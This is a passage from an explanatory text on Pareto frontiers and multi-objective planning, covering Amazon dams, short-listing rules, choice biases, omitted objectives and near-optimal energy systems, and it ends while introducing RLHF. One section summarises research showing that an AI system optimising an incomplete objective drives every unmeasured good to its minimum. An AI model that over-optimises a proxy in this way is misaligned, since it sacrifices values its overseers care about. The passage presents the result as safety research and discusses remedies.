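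The number of remaining plans can still grow exponentially. The algorithm therefore rounds each objective's value and keeps only one plan from each group with identical rounded values. The resulting error is bounded. If every objective is stated so that more is better, the computed set contains, for each plan on the true frontier, a plan that is at least (1 − ε) times as good on every objective. With ε = 0.1, that plan is at most 10% worse on any objective.

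Wu and colleagues tested this on the whole basin with energy, connectivity and earthquake risk as the three objectives. The algorithm returned 1,976 plans in about a minute with ε = 0.25, and 19,955 in about 1.7 hours with ε = 0.1. The number of options on a computed frontier therefore depends partly on how finely researchers choose to round.

Computing the frontier is much harder with six objectives than with three. In *Efficiently Approximating High-Dimensional Pareto Frontiers for Tree-Structured Networks Using Expansion and Compression* (2023), Bai, Shi and colleagues ran the algorithm on the whole basin with the same six objectives as Flecker and colleagues. It took more than ten days, even with ε set at 1.25. Read literally, the bound guarantees nothing at that setting, because 1 − ε is negative and any plan would satisfy it. Flecker and colleagues present guaranteed accuracy as an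 advantage over earlier methods, but the guarantee may be much weaker for six objectives than for three.

### One objective or one country at a time

Until 2012, dams had reduced the connectivity of the Amazon's rivers by less than 10 percent. Three very large dams completed between 2012 and 2016, two on the Madeira River and Belo Monte on the Xingu, then increased fragmentation by nearly 40 percent. Flecker and colleagues calculate that coordinated planning could have delivered up to four times today's capacity for the same loss of connectivity. On the other objectives, such as flow regulation, existing dams are much closer to the frontier.

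Planning for a single kind of damage would not have solved the problem, because different kinds favor different dams. Plans that protect connectivity often put dams high in the Andes, far from the river's mouth. Plans that protect sediment avoid those dams, because Andean rivers supply most of the nutrient-rich sediment that sustains the floodplains. About 60 percent of the proposed dams appear in every optimal plan for at least one kind of damage and in no optimal plan for another.

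The results also depend on the size of the area being optimised. When the researchers optimised energy and sediment for three western sub-basins, 36 of the 114 dams proposed there appeared in at least half of the optimal plans. When they optimised for the whole basin, only 21 did. For the Tapajós, an eastern river that carries little sediment, the count rose from 70 of 144 dams to 142. Building on a river with little sediment to lose makes sense for the basin as a whole, but for people living on the Tapajós it means that nearly every dam proposed for their river looks acceptable.

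Countries also do worse when they plan separately. The researchers compared coordinated planning with a scenario in which each country develops the same share of its own hydropower potential as well as it can. If the countries built half of their proposed capacity this way, their dams would trap substantially more sediment than under a coordinated plan. Dams in Ecuador often look much better in a plan for the whole basin than in a national one.

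However, Flecker and colleagues warn that Ecuador's dams might look worse if the model included earthquakes and the cost of sending electricity over long distances. Wu's team had included earthquake risk, but it is not among the six objectives of the 2022 study. None of the six measures how a plan divides the electricity and the damage between countries, which their governments will probably ask about first.

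When the algorithm optimizes for all six objectives, few dams appear in most of the optimal plans. For a target of 80 gigawatts, it found about 30 plans, which differ greatly in the damage they do. Because people cannot picture a frontier in six dimensions, the researchers built an interactive display, Amazon EcoVistas. They let society and decision-makers judge which kinds of damage matter most.

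They also suggest using the frontier as a first filter, to reject the most harmful dams before local people discuss the rest. This is sensible for a dam that does badly in every plan. But counting how often a dam appears in the optimal plans gives each plan equal weight, and a dam that appears in only 5 percent of them may still be in the plan a government would choose.

### The people living along the river

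Some of the environmental objectives reflect human needs. The Cary Institute, a US research centre, points out that sediment fertilises crops, fish provide food and income, and people travel by river. But none of the six objectives covers the people a reservoir would displace, the Indigenous land it would flood or the price of electricity. Flecker and colleagues acknowledge that planners need to add social, economic and political objectives.

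The builders of the Belo Monte dam avoided a large reservoir by diverting water from a 130-kilometre stretch of the Xingu called the Volta Grande. Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, reports in *Cientistas apontam impacto de Belo Monte como alerta para expansão hidrelétrica* (2026) that the weight of fish caught there fell by 34 percent after the dam began operating. According to The Independent's *Legal setbacks against a dam in the Amazon raise questions*, Brazilian courts found the social and environmental impacts far greater than forecast. The Supreme Court ordered the government to pay 19 million reais to Indigenous communities, and a local court told the operator to supply water to communities whose sources had dried up.

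Much of this harm depends on how the operator runs the dam. Sending more water through the turbines leaves less to flow past the villages. Flecker and colleagues could not include such decisions because most proposed dams have no operating plan yet, so one point on their frontier can represent very different conditions for people along the river. The energy objective has a similar weakness. Belo Monte has a capacity of 11,233 megawatts, but during the droughts of 2023 and 2024 it produced about 3 percent of that, according to Folhapress' *MME tenta driblar Ibama e ampliar poder sobre operação de Belo Monte* (2026).

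Brazil's ministries still disagree about who should set the flow. In March 2026 the energy ministry proposed that any structural change to the dam's operation should first go to a council chaired by the energy minister. Critics said this would undercut Ibama, the environmental agency that licenses the dam.

No government appears to have used the frontier to choose dams. The Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, a forum of the basin's countries, lists *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* in its online library, but that does not show that anyone uses it for planning. A new Brazilian law cuts licensing time for strategic projects from six or seven years to 12 months, which leaves less time to compare alternatives.

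### Why more objectives leave more options

Frontiers grow with the number of objectives even when the options stay the same. One option drops out only if another is at least as good on every objective, and each added objective gives the first another chance to be better at something. If two options have independent random scores, the probability that one particular option beats the other on every objective is 1/4 with two objectives and 1/1,024 with ten.

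The expected size of the frontier follows from a short argument. Take n options with independent random scores on two objectives, and line them up from best to worst on the first. The option in position k is on the frontier only if it beats everyone ahead of it on the second objective. It is equally likely to hold any rank among the first k, so its chance is 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

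1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is roughly ln n, the natural logarithm of n. For three objectives, the option in position k must avoid being dominated by those ahead of it on the remaining two. The same step works for any number of objectives m. If E(n, m) is the expected size of the frontier, then

E(n, m) = E(1, m − 1)/1 + E(2, m − 1)/2 + … + E(n, m − 1)/n.

For large n and fixed m, this is approximately (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!. With 1,000 options, the figures are:

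| Objectives | Expected number on the frontier | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 157 | 95 |
| 10 | 765 | 99 |

With ten objectives, dominance removes fewer than a quarter of the options. The approximation is far too low in that row because 1,000 options are too few for it to be accurate with ten objectives. It is more accurate for the Amazon's 2⁵⁰⁹ plans. If their scores were independent and random, about 350 plans would be on the frontier with two objectives and about 46 billion with six.

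Real scores are related, which can change these numbers greatly. If two objectives always rank the options the same way, the second adds nothing. Ten objectives consisting of two objectives copied five times each would leave 7.5 of 1,000 options on the frontier rather than 765. If every gain on one objective is a loss on another, all 1,000 options are on the frontier. The Amazon has both kinds of relationship. Adding dams generally increases both energy and damage, which keeps plans of very different sizes on the frontier. The kinds of damage partly overlap, but choosing sites to reduce one kind can increase another.

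Even a rough map of such a frontier needs many points. A frontier with m objectives is usually a surface with m − 1 dimensions, because once the values of all but one objective are fixed, only the best value of the last remains to be found. Dividing each dimension into ten steps takes about 10^(m−1) points, which is 10 for two objectives, 100,000 for six and a billion for ten. The exact count depends on the grid. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) uses a grid with K(N + 1)^(K−1) − (K − 1) points for K objectives and N steps, which is 599,995 points for six objectives and nine steps.

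Roy and colleagues conclude that the more objectives there are, the less practical it is to weigh them after the computation, unless the procedure becomes more interactive. A person or a program has to reduce the number of options before people see them.

### Three rules, three different short lists

The most direct remedy is to show a few options that represent the rest. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* compares three rules for choosing them. We can see how the rules differ using the four undominated transit plans from the beginning: A (100 million and 40 minutes), B (120 million and 30 minutes), E (135 million and 29 minutes) and C (150 million and 26 minutes). Suppose the council has time for only two, and the analyst divides each objective by its range, 50 million and 14 minutes respectively.

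| Rule | What it aims for | Plans the council sees |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | the plans shown differ as much as possible | A and C |
| Coverage | no hidden plan is far from the nearest plan shown | A and E |
| Directed coverage | no hidden plan is much better than its closest substitute | A and B |

Uniformity and coverage both measure the distance between two plans by adding up the differences on each objective. Directed coverage, which the paper introduces, counts only what the council would lose by taking the plan shown instead of the hidden one:

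loss = max(a₁ − s₁, 0) + … + max(a_d − s_d, 0),

where a is the hidden plan, s is the plan shown, d is the number of objectives and higher scores are better. If the council sees B but not E, it loses one minute, or 0.07 of the range. If it sees E but not B, it loses 15 million, or 0.3. Directed coverage therefore prefers B, while ordinary coverage treats the two plans as equally far apart in both directions.

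All three rules sound fair, but each gives the council a different alternative to A.

Under uniformity and coverage, improving a plan can also remove it from the list. Suppose engineers cut plan A's journey time from 40 minutes to 31 at no extra cost. A is now 20 million cheaper than B and only a minute slower. But if the scale stays the same, coverage drops A and shows B and C, because A is now close enough to B for B to represent it. Directed coverage keeps A on the list.

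The paper tests the rules against five requirements, one of which is that improving an option must not remove it from the list. Uniformity and directed coverage each meet two of the five, and coverage meets one. The best list can also be hard to compute. With two objectives, a computer can find it efficiently under uniformity or coverage, but with three or more the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

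### Merging objectives or asking for limits first

Another remedy is to use fewer objectives, as BRIGHT did by grouping eleven radiotherapy aims into two scores. Bai and colleagues tried this in two ways for the Amazon. The first runs the algorithm on energy and two kinds of damage at a time, covering all ten pairs of damage types, and pools the results. The second combines several kinds of damage into a weighted sum before running the algorithm. Both then score every plan on all six objectives and discard the dominated ones.

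The team compared the methods by dividing the space of possible scores into small cells and counting the undominated cells that each method reached. For the whole Amazon, the two shortcuts together reached 12,044. The direct search with all six objectives reached none, because the shortcuts had found a better plan for each one it returned. Considering fewer objectives at a time gave better plans when judged on all six, because the algorithm no longer had to round so coarsely.

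This comparison shows which method did better, not how much of the true frontier either one found. When Bai and colleagues used pairs of objectives to approximate a three-objective frontier, they found only its edges. The shortcut can miss a plan that is moderately good on everything, because such a plan may not be optimal for any smaller group of objectives. Adding the kinds of damage together into combined objectives helps fill the gaps, but the team weighted them equally within each sum. Decision-makers still see all six scores for each plan, although they may not know that those weights influenced where the computer searched.

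People can also narrow the search by stating some of their preferences first. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, ask for two numbers per objective. No acceptable option may cross the hard bound, and the soft bound is a target beyond which further improvement matters less. These numbers define a utility function for each objective, which converts a raw score into a measure of usefulness. The function is monotonic, meaning that a better score never has lower utility, and it has a ceiling so that no single objective can overwhelm the rest.

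In the transit example, a hard bound of 140 million would remove plan C. A soft bound of 30 minutes would make E's extra minute worth little, and B would usually beat E.

The computer then samples many options within the bounds and picks a small set that should serve the decision-maker well whatever weights they turn out to have. For a set of options C and possible weights λ, it looks at the ratio

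utility of the best option in C ÷ utility of the best option overall,

and chooses C so that the ratio is as high as possible for the least favourable λ. Chen and colleagues report that in tests on engineering design and language models, five options captured over 99 percent of the utility of the full sample.

That figure suggests that a very short list can be enough, but only if the bounds are right. The test measures utility with the functions people stated at the start, so it can't detect a bound they would have relaxed after seeing how it worsened the other objectives, like the brainstem limit one radiotherapy physician gave up.

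The 80-gigawatt target in the Amazon is a partial preference of the same kind. It reduces an enormous frontier to about 30 plans, which people could plausibly study. But a government that starts from 80 gigawatts won't see how much damage it could avoid by building 70 gigawatts of hydropower and getting the other 10 from solar plants.

### Does the list sway the choice?

These remedies all produce a short list, and psychologists have found that the options on a list can affect which one people choose. Most of their experiments involve consumers making quick decisions, so the effects may be smaller among officials who study dams for months. But like those consumers, officials compare unfamiliar options by their scores, and they may be just as unsure what they want.

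The usual reason for a short list is that too many options overwhelm people, but this does not hold in general. In *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, 60 percent against 40, but only 3 percent of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies.

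A later meta-analysis, *Choice Overload* by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), explains some of those differences. More options do harm when the options are complex, the task is difficult or people are unsure of their preferences. Choosing among thirty dam plans with six scores each probably meets all three conditions, which is a good case for shortening the list.

When people choose from a short list, however, they tend to pick the middle option. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked 106 people to choose between two Minolta cameras, one at about $170 and a better one at about $240. They split evenly. Of another 115 people who could also choose a third camera at about $470, 57 percent chose the $240 camera, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive. If people had fixed preferences, adding a camera could not increase the $240 model's share. This shift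 toward the middle option is called the compromise effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Extremeness Aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) finds it across many published experiments, although its size varies.

An analyst who prunes a frontier therefore also chooses which plan looks like the compromise. In the transit example, that is plan B if the council sees A, B and C, but plan E if it sees A, E and C. All the plans on both lists are undominated, and either list could pass for a fair summary.

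Pareto frontiers give some protection against another trick, the decoy. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed that an option can gain buyers when the list also includes one that it dominates but its rival does not. Transit plan D could be a decoy for B. It is slower and more expensive than B but faster than A, so showing it might make B look better than A. The frontier excludes D because B dominates it.

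The effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce it 91 times and clearly succeeded in only 11. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it mostly when participants compared numbers, and rarely when participants saw pictures or tried the products. Frontier displays consist largely of numbers, so removing decoys is still worthwhile.

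Removing the dominated options doesn't stop people from favoring the middle option, since all three of Simonson and Tversky's cameras could be on a frontier. It may also leave some decoys, because a dam plan that is much worse than another on five objectives can stay on the frontier if it is slightly better on the sixth. Such plans are likely to be more common when there are many objectives, and people may react to them much as they would to dominated ones.

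The first option on the screen may also influence which plan people choose. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) replicated this effect, called anchoring, with other questions across 36 samples and 6,344 participants. Participants in these studies were estimating facts, so the results don't show how much a slider's starting position would influence a choice between plans. Designers could test this by giving users different starting points and comparing the plans they choose.

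Extreme options can also distort the weights people state. Suppose the council says cost and journey time are equally important, and the analyst takes this to mean that the full range of one is worth the full range of the other. With plans A, B, E and C, the ranges are 50 million and 14 minutes, so a minute is worth about 3.6 million and B wins. Then a tunnel is added that costs 350 million and takes 25 minutes. It belongs on the frontier because it is the fastest plan, though hardly anyone would want it. The ranges grow to 250 million and 15 minutes, so a minute is now worth about 16.7 million and C wins.

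The council could prevent this by lowering its weight for journey time when the tunnel appears, but people tend to adjust too little. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges of attributes and found that participants changed their weights too little. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that people adjusted more when they made explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance directly. An analyst would therefore do better to ask the council how many millions it would pay to save a minute.

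## Energy plans for Europe: when an objective is missing

The ways of shortening a crowded frontier all assume that the plan people would like best is on it. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that when planners omit an important objective, the best plan may instead lie in the "inferior region", among the plans that others dominate on the remaining objectives.

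Transit plan D, which the city's analyst discarded because B dominates it, could be such a plan if someone counted the homes each plan would demolish.

| Plan | Homes demolished | On the frontier for cost and time | On the frontier when homes count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | yes | yes |
| B | 200 | yes | yes |
| C | 180 | yes | yes |
| D | 0 | no | yes |
| E | 160 | yes | yes |

D costs 20 million more than B and is two minutes slower, but it saves 200 homes. Many councils would accept that trade. But if nobody counts the homes, the council chooses among four plans that each demolish at least 150. Its members may well notice the demolitions on the maps and still conclude that the city can't have a new line without them.

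This problem is worse than the one with plan E, which weighted sums missed but other methods found, because every correct method of computing the frontier for cost and time leaves D out. The four plans the council sees belong on the frontier and stay there when homes become a third objective, but the council can't tell from them that a fifth plan exists.

### When every option sacrifices the same thing

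In the transit example, the council misses one good plan because an objective was left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result about a system that pursues a single incomplete objective. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can. Each attribute has a minimum value.

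Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. The total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1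 and the other two are zero, which leaves a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the first theorem alone doesn't make the outcome bad, since people might be able to live with the minimum. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The system will end up below any given level of total value, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable (mathematically, that the set of feasible states worth at least any given amount is compact). Diminishing returns are a common reason for this assumption to hold. On the website, the loss is limited because the scores stop at zero.

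The first result still holds when people choose from a frontier, because almost the same proof applies. If people can always give up a little of an unmeasured good to get more of a measured one, without losing any of the other measured ones, then any option that keeps more than the minimum of the unmeasured good is dominated. Another option is better on one objective and equal on the rest, so the dominated option is not on the frontier. Every option on the frontier therefore keeps only the minimum of the unmeasured good, and the decision-maker can't get more of it by choosing a different option.

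The fine exchanges this argument relies on are not always possible. The five transit plans are too few to allow them, which is why A demolishes 50 fewer homes than B. Some goods also increase together instead of competing. If the cost of each plan included fair compensation for homeowners, cheap plans would tend to save homes even if that wasn't an objective. The argument is most worrying when a computer can adjust the options finely and the omitted good takes up money or space that the measured objectives could use.

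Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to keep the system from changing any attribute that its objective omits, which is hard when those attributes are many and unknown. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if each new objective covers the attributes that matter most at the time, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works on reducing the risk from badly specified objectives by limiting how hard a system optimises.

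### People overlook half of their own objectives

Revising an objective helps only if people notice what is missing. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well people can list what matters to them in a decision they know well. Business students first wrote down every objective they could think of for choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. They then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down.

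| Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time degree | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive degree | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The last three columns are averages per person. In each study, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant.

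The objectives people missed were often important to them. In the first study, 71 percent of participants did not list at least one of their own top five. In the second, participants ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 percent had missed the most important one. The internship students did no better, even though they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through.

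A master list might also lead people to call an objective important just because they read it there, but one result from the internship study suggests that this was not the main reason. To check that the students were paying attention, the researchers added to the rating forms an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average importance rating was 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for objectives the students had recognised and 7.4 for those they had listed themselves, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. As Bond and colleagues acknowledge, the studies do not show that forgetting objectives led anyone to a worse choice.

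Experienced managers had the same difficulty. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the aims of Seagate Software, which Seagate was assembling from a dozen acquisitions, and let them add to their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed as a group that these were the company's objectives. On average, each executive had named only 36 percent of them.

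In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for prompts that would help people list more of their objectives. They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half of those who gave an explanation said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. In the experiments that followed, it helped most to give people the names of categories to fill in, or to tell them that important objectives were still missing and challenge them to find more. Sample objectives helped less.

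These prompts take almost no effort to use, and a planner who consults many people will get a fuller list than any one of them could write alone. But the combined list can still omit something that nobody thought of, so planners need a method that works with an incomplete list.

### Plans that cost a little more

Brill recommended using optimisation to generate alternatives and stimulate people's creativity. This idea grew into a technique called modelling to generate alternatives, or MGA. An analyst finds the cheapest plan, decides how much more a plan may cost, and then searches within that limit for plans that differ as much as possible from those already found. These near-optimal plans may be better than the cheapest one on something the model leaves out.

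Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, give the formula for a version that researchers use to plan energy systems. At its core, the computer has to

minimise Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + s) × cost₀.

Here xᵢⱼ is the capacity of technology i built at location j, cost₀ is the cost of the cheapest plan, and s is the allowed excess over that cost, for example 0.1 for 10 percent. The plan must also meet all energy demand. The weight wᵢⱼ is a penalty that grows each time an earlier plan uses that technology at that location, which pushes each new search towards a different plan. In some searches the analyst adds a second term, ± b Σ xⱼ, which pushes the capacity of one chosen technology as low or as high as the cost limit allows.

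As a small example, take a region that needs ten units of capacity. A unit costs 10 million as wind power in the north, 10.5 million as wind power in the south and 11.5 million as solar power. With an allowed excess of 10 percent, three searches could give these plans:

| Penalised in the search | Wind, north | Wind, south | Solar | Cost (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
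| wind in the north | 0 | 10 | 0 | 105 |
| wind in both places | 3.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 110 |

If cost is the only objective, the first plan dominates the other two. But the second plan has no turbines in the north, and the third plan has only one-third as many turbines overall. If people care about either difference, they can choose one of those plans. San Francisco's officials chose their school schedule from a similar set of options.

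### Four hundred and forty-one energy systems

*Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) applied the method to Europe. Its model divides the continent into 98 regions and balances supply and demand every two hours for a year. It covers electricity, heating, transport and industry, allows no energy imports from outside Europe, and relies mainly on wind and solar power. The researchers generated 441 carbon-neutral systems that cost at most 10 percent more than the cheapest one.

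They described each system with nine measures chosen from debates about energy policy. Six of them show how much the systems differ:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Power that all storage can deliver at once | 0.03 terawatts | 11 terawatts |
| Wind and solar power that goes unused | 0% | 6% |
| Share of available biofuel used | 0% | 100% |
| Average yearly electricity imports per country | 4 terawatt-hours | 69 terawatt-hours |
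| Share of heat from electricity | 4% | 100% |
| Share of road transport that is electric | 53% | 100% |

A carbon-neutral Europe can use all of the available biofuel supply or almost none. A study that reported only the cheapest system would have given one number in each row, and a reader might have believed that Europe has to use the amount of biofuel listed.

The choices still constrain each other. Systems that use little biofuel need a lot of electric heating, and their electric cars have to charge when power is plentiful. Pickering and colleagues scaled each of the nine measures to its maximum and counted a system as low on a measure if it came within 15 percentage points of the lowest value. No system was low on more than four. They had defined every measure so that less was broadly preferable, and treated a low share of electric heating as an advantage because households would have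 to change less. Someone who wants to replace gas boilers quickly might prefer a high share.

The best evidence that the method helps with omitted objectives concerns the location of synthetic fuel production, which none of the nine measures recorded. Many of the systems concentrated this production in Britain and Ireland, where the wind is strong. But the researchers looked for a system with less than 10 percent of hydrogen production there and found one. It moved production to eastern Europe and needed many more transmission lines and all the available biofuel. A government that cared where the factories went could have found this system in the set, even though nobody had asked for it in advance.

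The search could find it because it penalised reusing locations, so the systems differed in location as well as technology. The search would have been less useful to someone worried about, say, working conditions in the factories, which don't depend on anything the model can vary.

### Steering the search with people's favourites

A computer can't generate every near-optimal system for a whole country, so modellers have to choose which differences to look for. Lombardi and Pfenninger propose letting stakeholders guide that choice. Stakeholders pick their favourites from a first set of systems. For each favourite, a program identifies any technology whose capacity is more than 15 percent above or below the average for the whole set. It then searches for new systems with more of the technologies that were above average in the favourites and less of those that were below average.

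This way, people don't have to explain why they like a system. Someone who wants Portugal to depend less on foreign energy can pick a system in which it does, and the program may infer a preference for offshore wind, domestic hydrogen and fewer cross-border cables.

The researchers tested the procedure on a model of Portugal with invented stakeholders. They assumed five preferences based on earlier interviews, such as less imported energy and less reliance on hydrogen. The first search produced 260 systems and the guided search produced 270. The researchers then scored each system on all five preferences, weighted equally. About 1 percent of the systems from the first search came within 25 percent of the best score, compared with about 18 percent from the guided search.

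That is a large gain, but the researchers scored the results on the same preferences that had guided the search. The test shows that a program can follow preferences it has to infer from favourites, but not whether real people would agree on one of the extra systems. Lombardi and Pfenninger say the method can make agreement easier but can't guarantee it.

The inference also went wrong in places. One invented stakeholder wanted wind farms spread evenly between regions, but the program inferred from their favourite design a preference for less onshore wind and more offshore wind in Portugal. Another wanted little new infrastructure, and the guided search produced fewer such systems than the first search had, because it pushes technologies to extremes, which usually means building more. The program forms a simple model of people by guessing what they want from what they pick, whereas an ordinary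 frontier needs no such model because it is computed before anyone states a preference.

### What 126 residents of Longyearbyen chose

Researchers have rarely shown near-optimal plans to the people who would live with them. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues did so in Longyearbyen, a Norwegian Arctic settlement that has switched from coal to diesel and is looking for something cleaner (*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, 2025). The settlement is about 950 kilometres from the mainland and has to produce its own electricity and heat.

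The researchers computed 56,050 designs in advance. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5 percent of the population, tried them in public places, mostly for 5 to 20 minutes each. Five sliders set the investment in wind, solar, heat storage, hydrogen and imported green fuels. When someone moved a slider, the program adjusted the range of the others so that any combination would keep the town supplied. The screen showed seven results, including emissions, electricity price and the visual impact of wind turbines.

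Most residents moved away from the cheapest design, which included no solar power or hydrogen storage, and invested considerably in both. Those who said they had prioritised a particular result generally did better on it than those who hadn't, except on the price of heat. This suggests that people could use the sliders to get what they wanted, even in a few minutes.

It is much less clear how much the residents were willing to pay. Their median design cost 91 percent more than the cheapest, but when the researchers asked afterwards how much extra would be acceptable, the median answer was 15 percent. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the cost on the screen may not have felt real, and that some residents may have expected the Norwegian government, which already subsidises the town heavily, to pay. The interface may also have contributed, because it allowed designs costing up to 125 percent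 more than the cheapest and offered a wider choice of designs at higher costs. Someone who moved the sliders without watching the cost could easily end up with an expensive design.

Some residents wanted options that no slider offered, such as nuclear power, geothermal energy, lower consumption or a return to coal. The researchers had excluded coal because it conflicted with Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Both reasons are sensible, but a near-optimal set can only include plans that the model can represent. Lower consumption is a different kind of request from another power source, because including it would have required the researchers to model people's habits as well as power plants.

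### How much worse, and different in what way?

Someone has to decide how much worse than the best a plan may be, and too small a margin can exclude the plan the method is meant to keep. Suppose the city's analyst also keeps any transit plan that is at most 10 percent worse than some frontier plan on both cost and journey time. D comes closest to qualifying when compared with E, which takes 29 minutes. Ten percent more is 31.9 minutes and D takes 32, so the council would lose the only plan that saves every home over a difference of six seconds.

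A larger margin would include D, but analysts can't know how large to make it without knowing what they left out and how much people care about it. Past decisions give a rough idea. Vågerö and colleagues cite estimates that the United Kingdom's energy system has cost 9 to 24 percent more than the optimum, and that the median excess in long-term energy transitions in European countries was above 40 percent. The 10 percent that Pickering and colleagues allowed is small by comparison. But some of the real excess was presumably due to waste or bad forecasting, so it doesn't measure what people would knowingly pay for other goals.

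The measure of difference matters just as much, because whoever defines it is guessing what kind of objective might be missing. Suppose D runs along a disused railway and the other plans cut through a neighbourhood. A search for different routes will find D quickly, but a search for different vehicles may return a bus version of B that demolishes the same 200 homes.

A wide margin and a broad definition of difference also bring back the problem of too many options. Pickering and colleagues note that Europe has infinitely many near-optimal systems, so 441 is just the number they computed. They looked for systems at the extremes, so a feature shared by most of the 441 isn't necessarily common among near-optimal systems, or advisable. An analyst has to shorten the list to make it manageable, which risks influencing the choice, as shortening a frontier does. The risk may be greater here, because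 the obvious way to sort the plans is by their scores on the modelled objectives, which would put D near the bottom.

People also have to notice what makes an unusual plan attractive. A council member may realise that D avoids the neighbourhood if they see it on a map, but will reject it, as the analyst did, if they see only "140 million, 32 minutes". Pickering and colleagues published maps of where turbines, power lines and fuel factories would go in several of their systems, which gives people a chance to spot concerns that the nine measures leave out.

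### Objectives that people cannot define yet

The number of demolished homes is a simple kind of omitted objective, because once someone mentions it, an analyst can count the homes and compute a new frontier that includes D. Category names, challenges and long consultations help here because people already know what they want and just haven't said it. None of these would have prevented the lung committee's mistake with blood type, which came mainly from a wrong prediction.

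Other objectives are harder because people can't yet say what would count as achieving them. In the poster survey, 6 percent of those who explained their omissions said they hadn't been able to put the objectives into words. Someone may want an energy system that feels less centralised, or fairly distributed wind farms, but be unable to name a quantity that a computer could minimise. A master list won't solve this, because ticking "fairness" doesn't define it. Comparing concrete plans can help, as it did for the clinicians who rejected badly shaped radiation doses before they could specify a good shape. Near-optimal plans give people more to compare, and Lombardi and Pfenninger's method can use people's reactions before they can define the objective.

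An analyst risks defining such an objective too early. About half of the participants in Longyearbyen said they had prioritised low vulnerability, which the screen showed as a single score. Vågerö and colleagues had taken the score's components from the town's energy plan and chosen the weights themselves: 50 percent for dependence on imports, 20 percent for dependence on the weather, 20 percent for a lack of stored heat and 10 percent for technical complexity. With these weights, switching a tenth of the town's energy supply from imported fuel to wind power lowers the score by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, if nothing else changes. A resident who worries more about a windless week in January than about a late ship would have thought this switch made the town more vulnerable, even though the score fell.

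## Language models with adjustable trade-offs

The researchers in Longyearbyen had to write a formula for vulnerability before residents could trade it against cost, but developers of language models rarely try to write one for a good answer. Instead, they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

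He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, give the usual formulas. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores so that

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes close to the share of people who prefer y to y′. The developer then tunes the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

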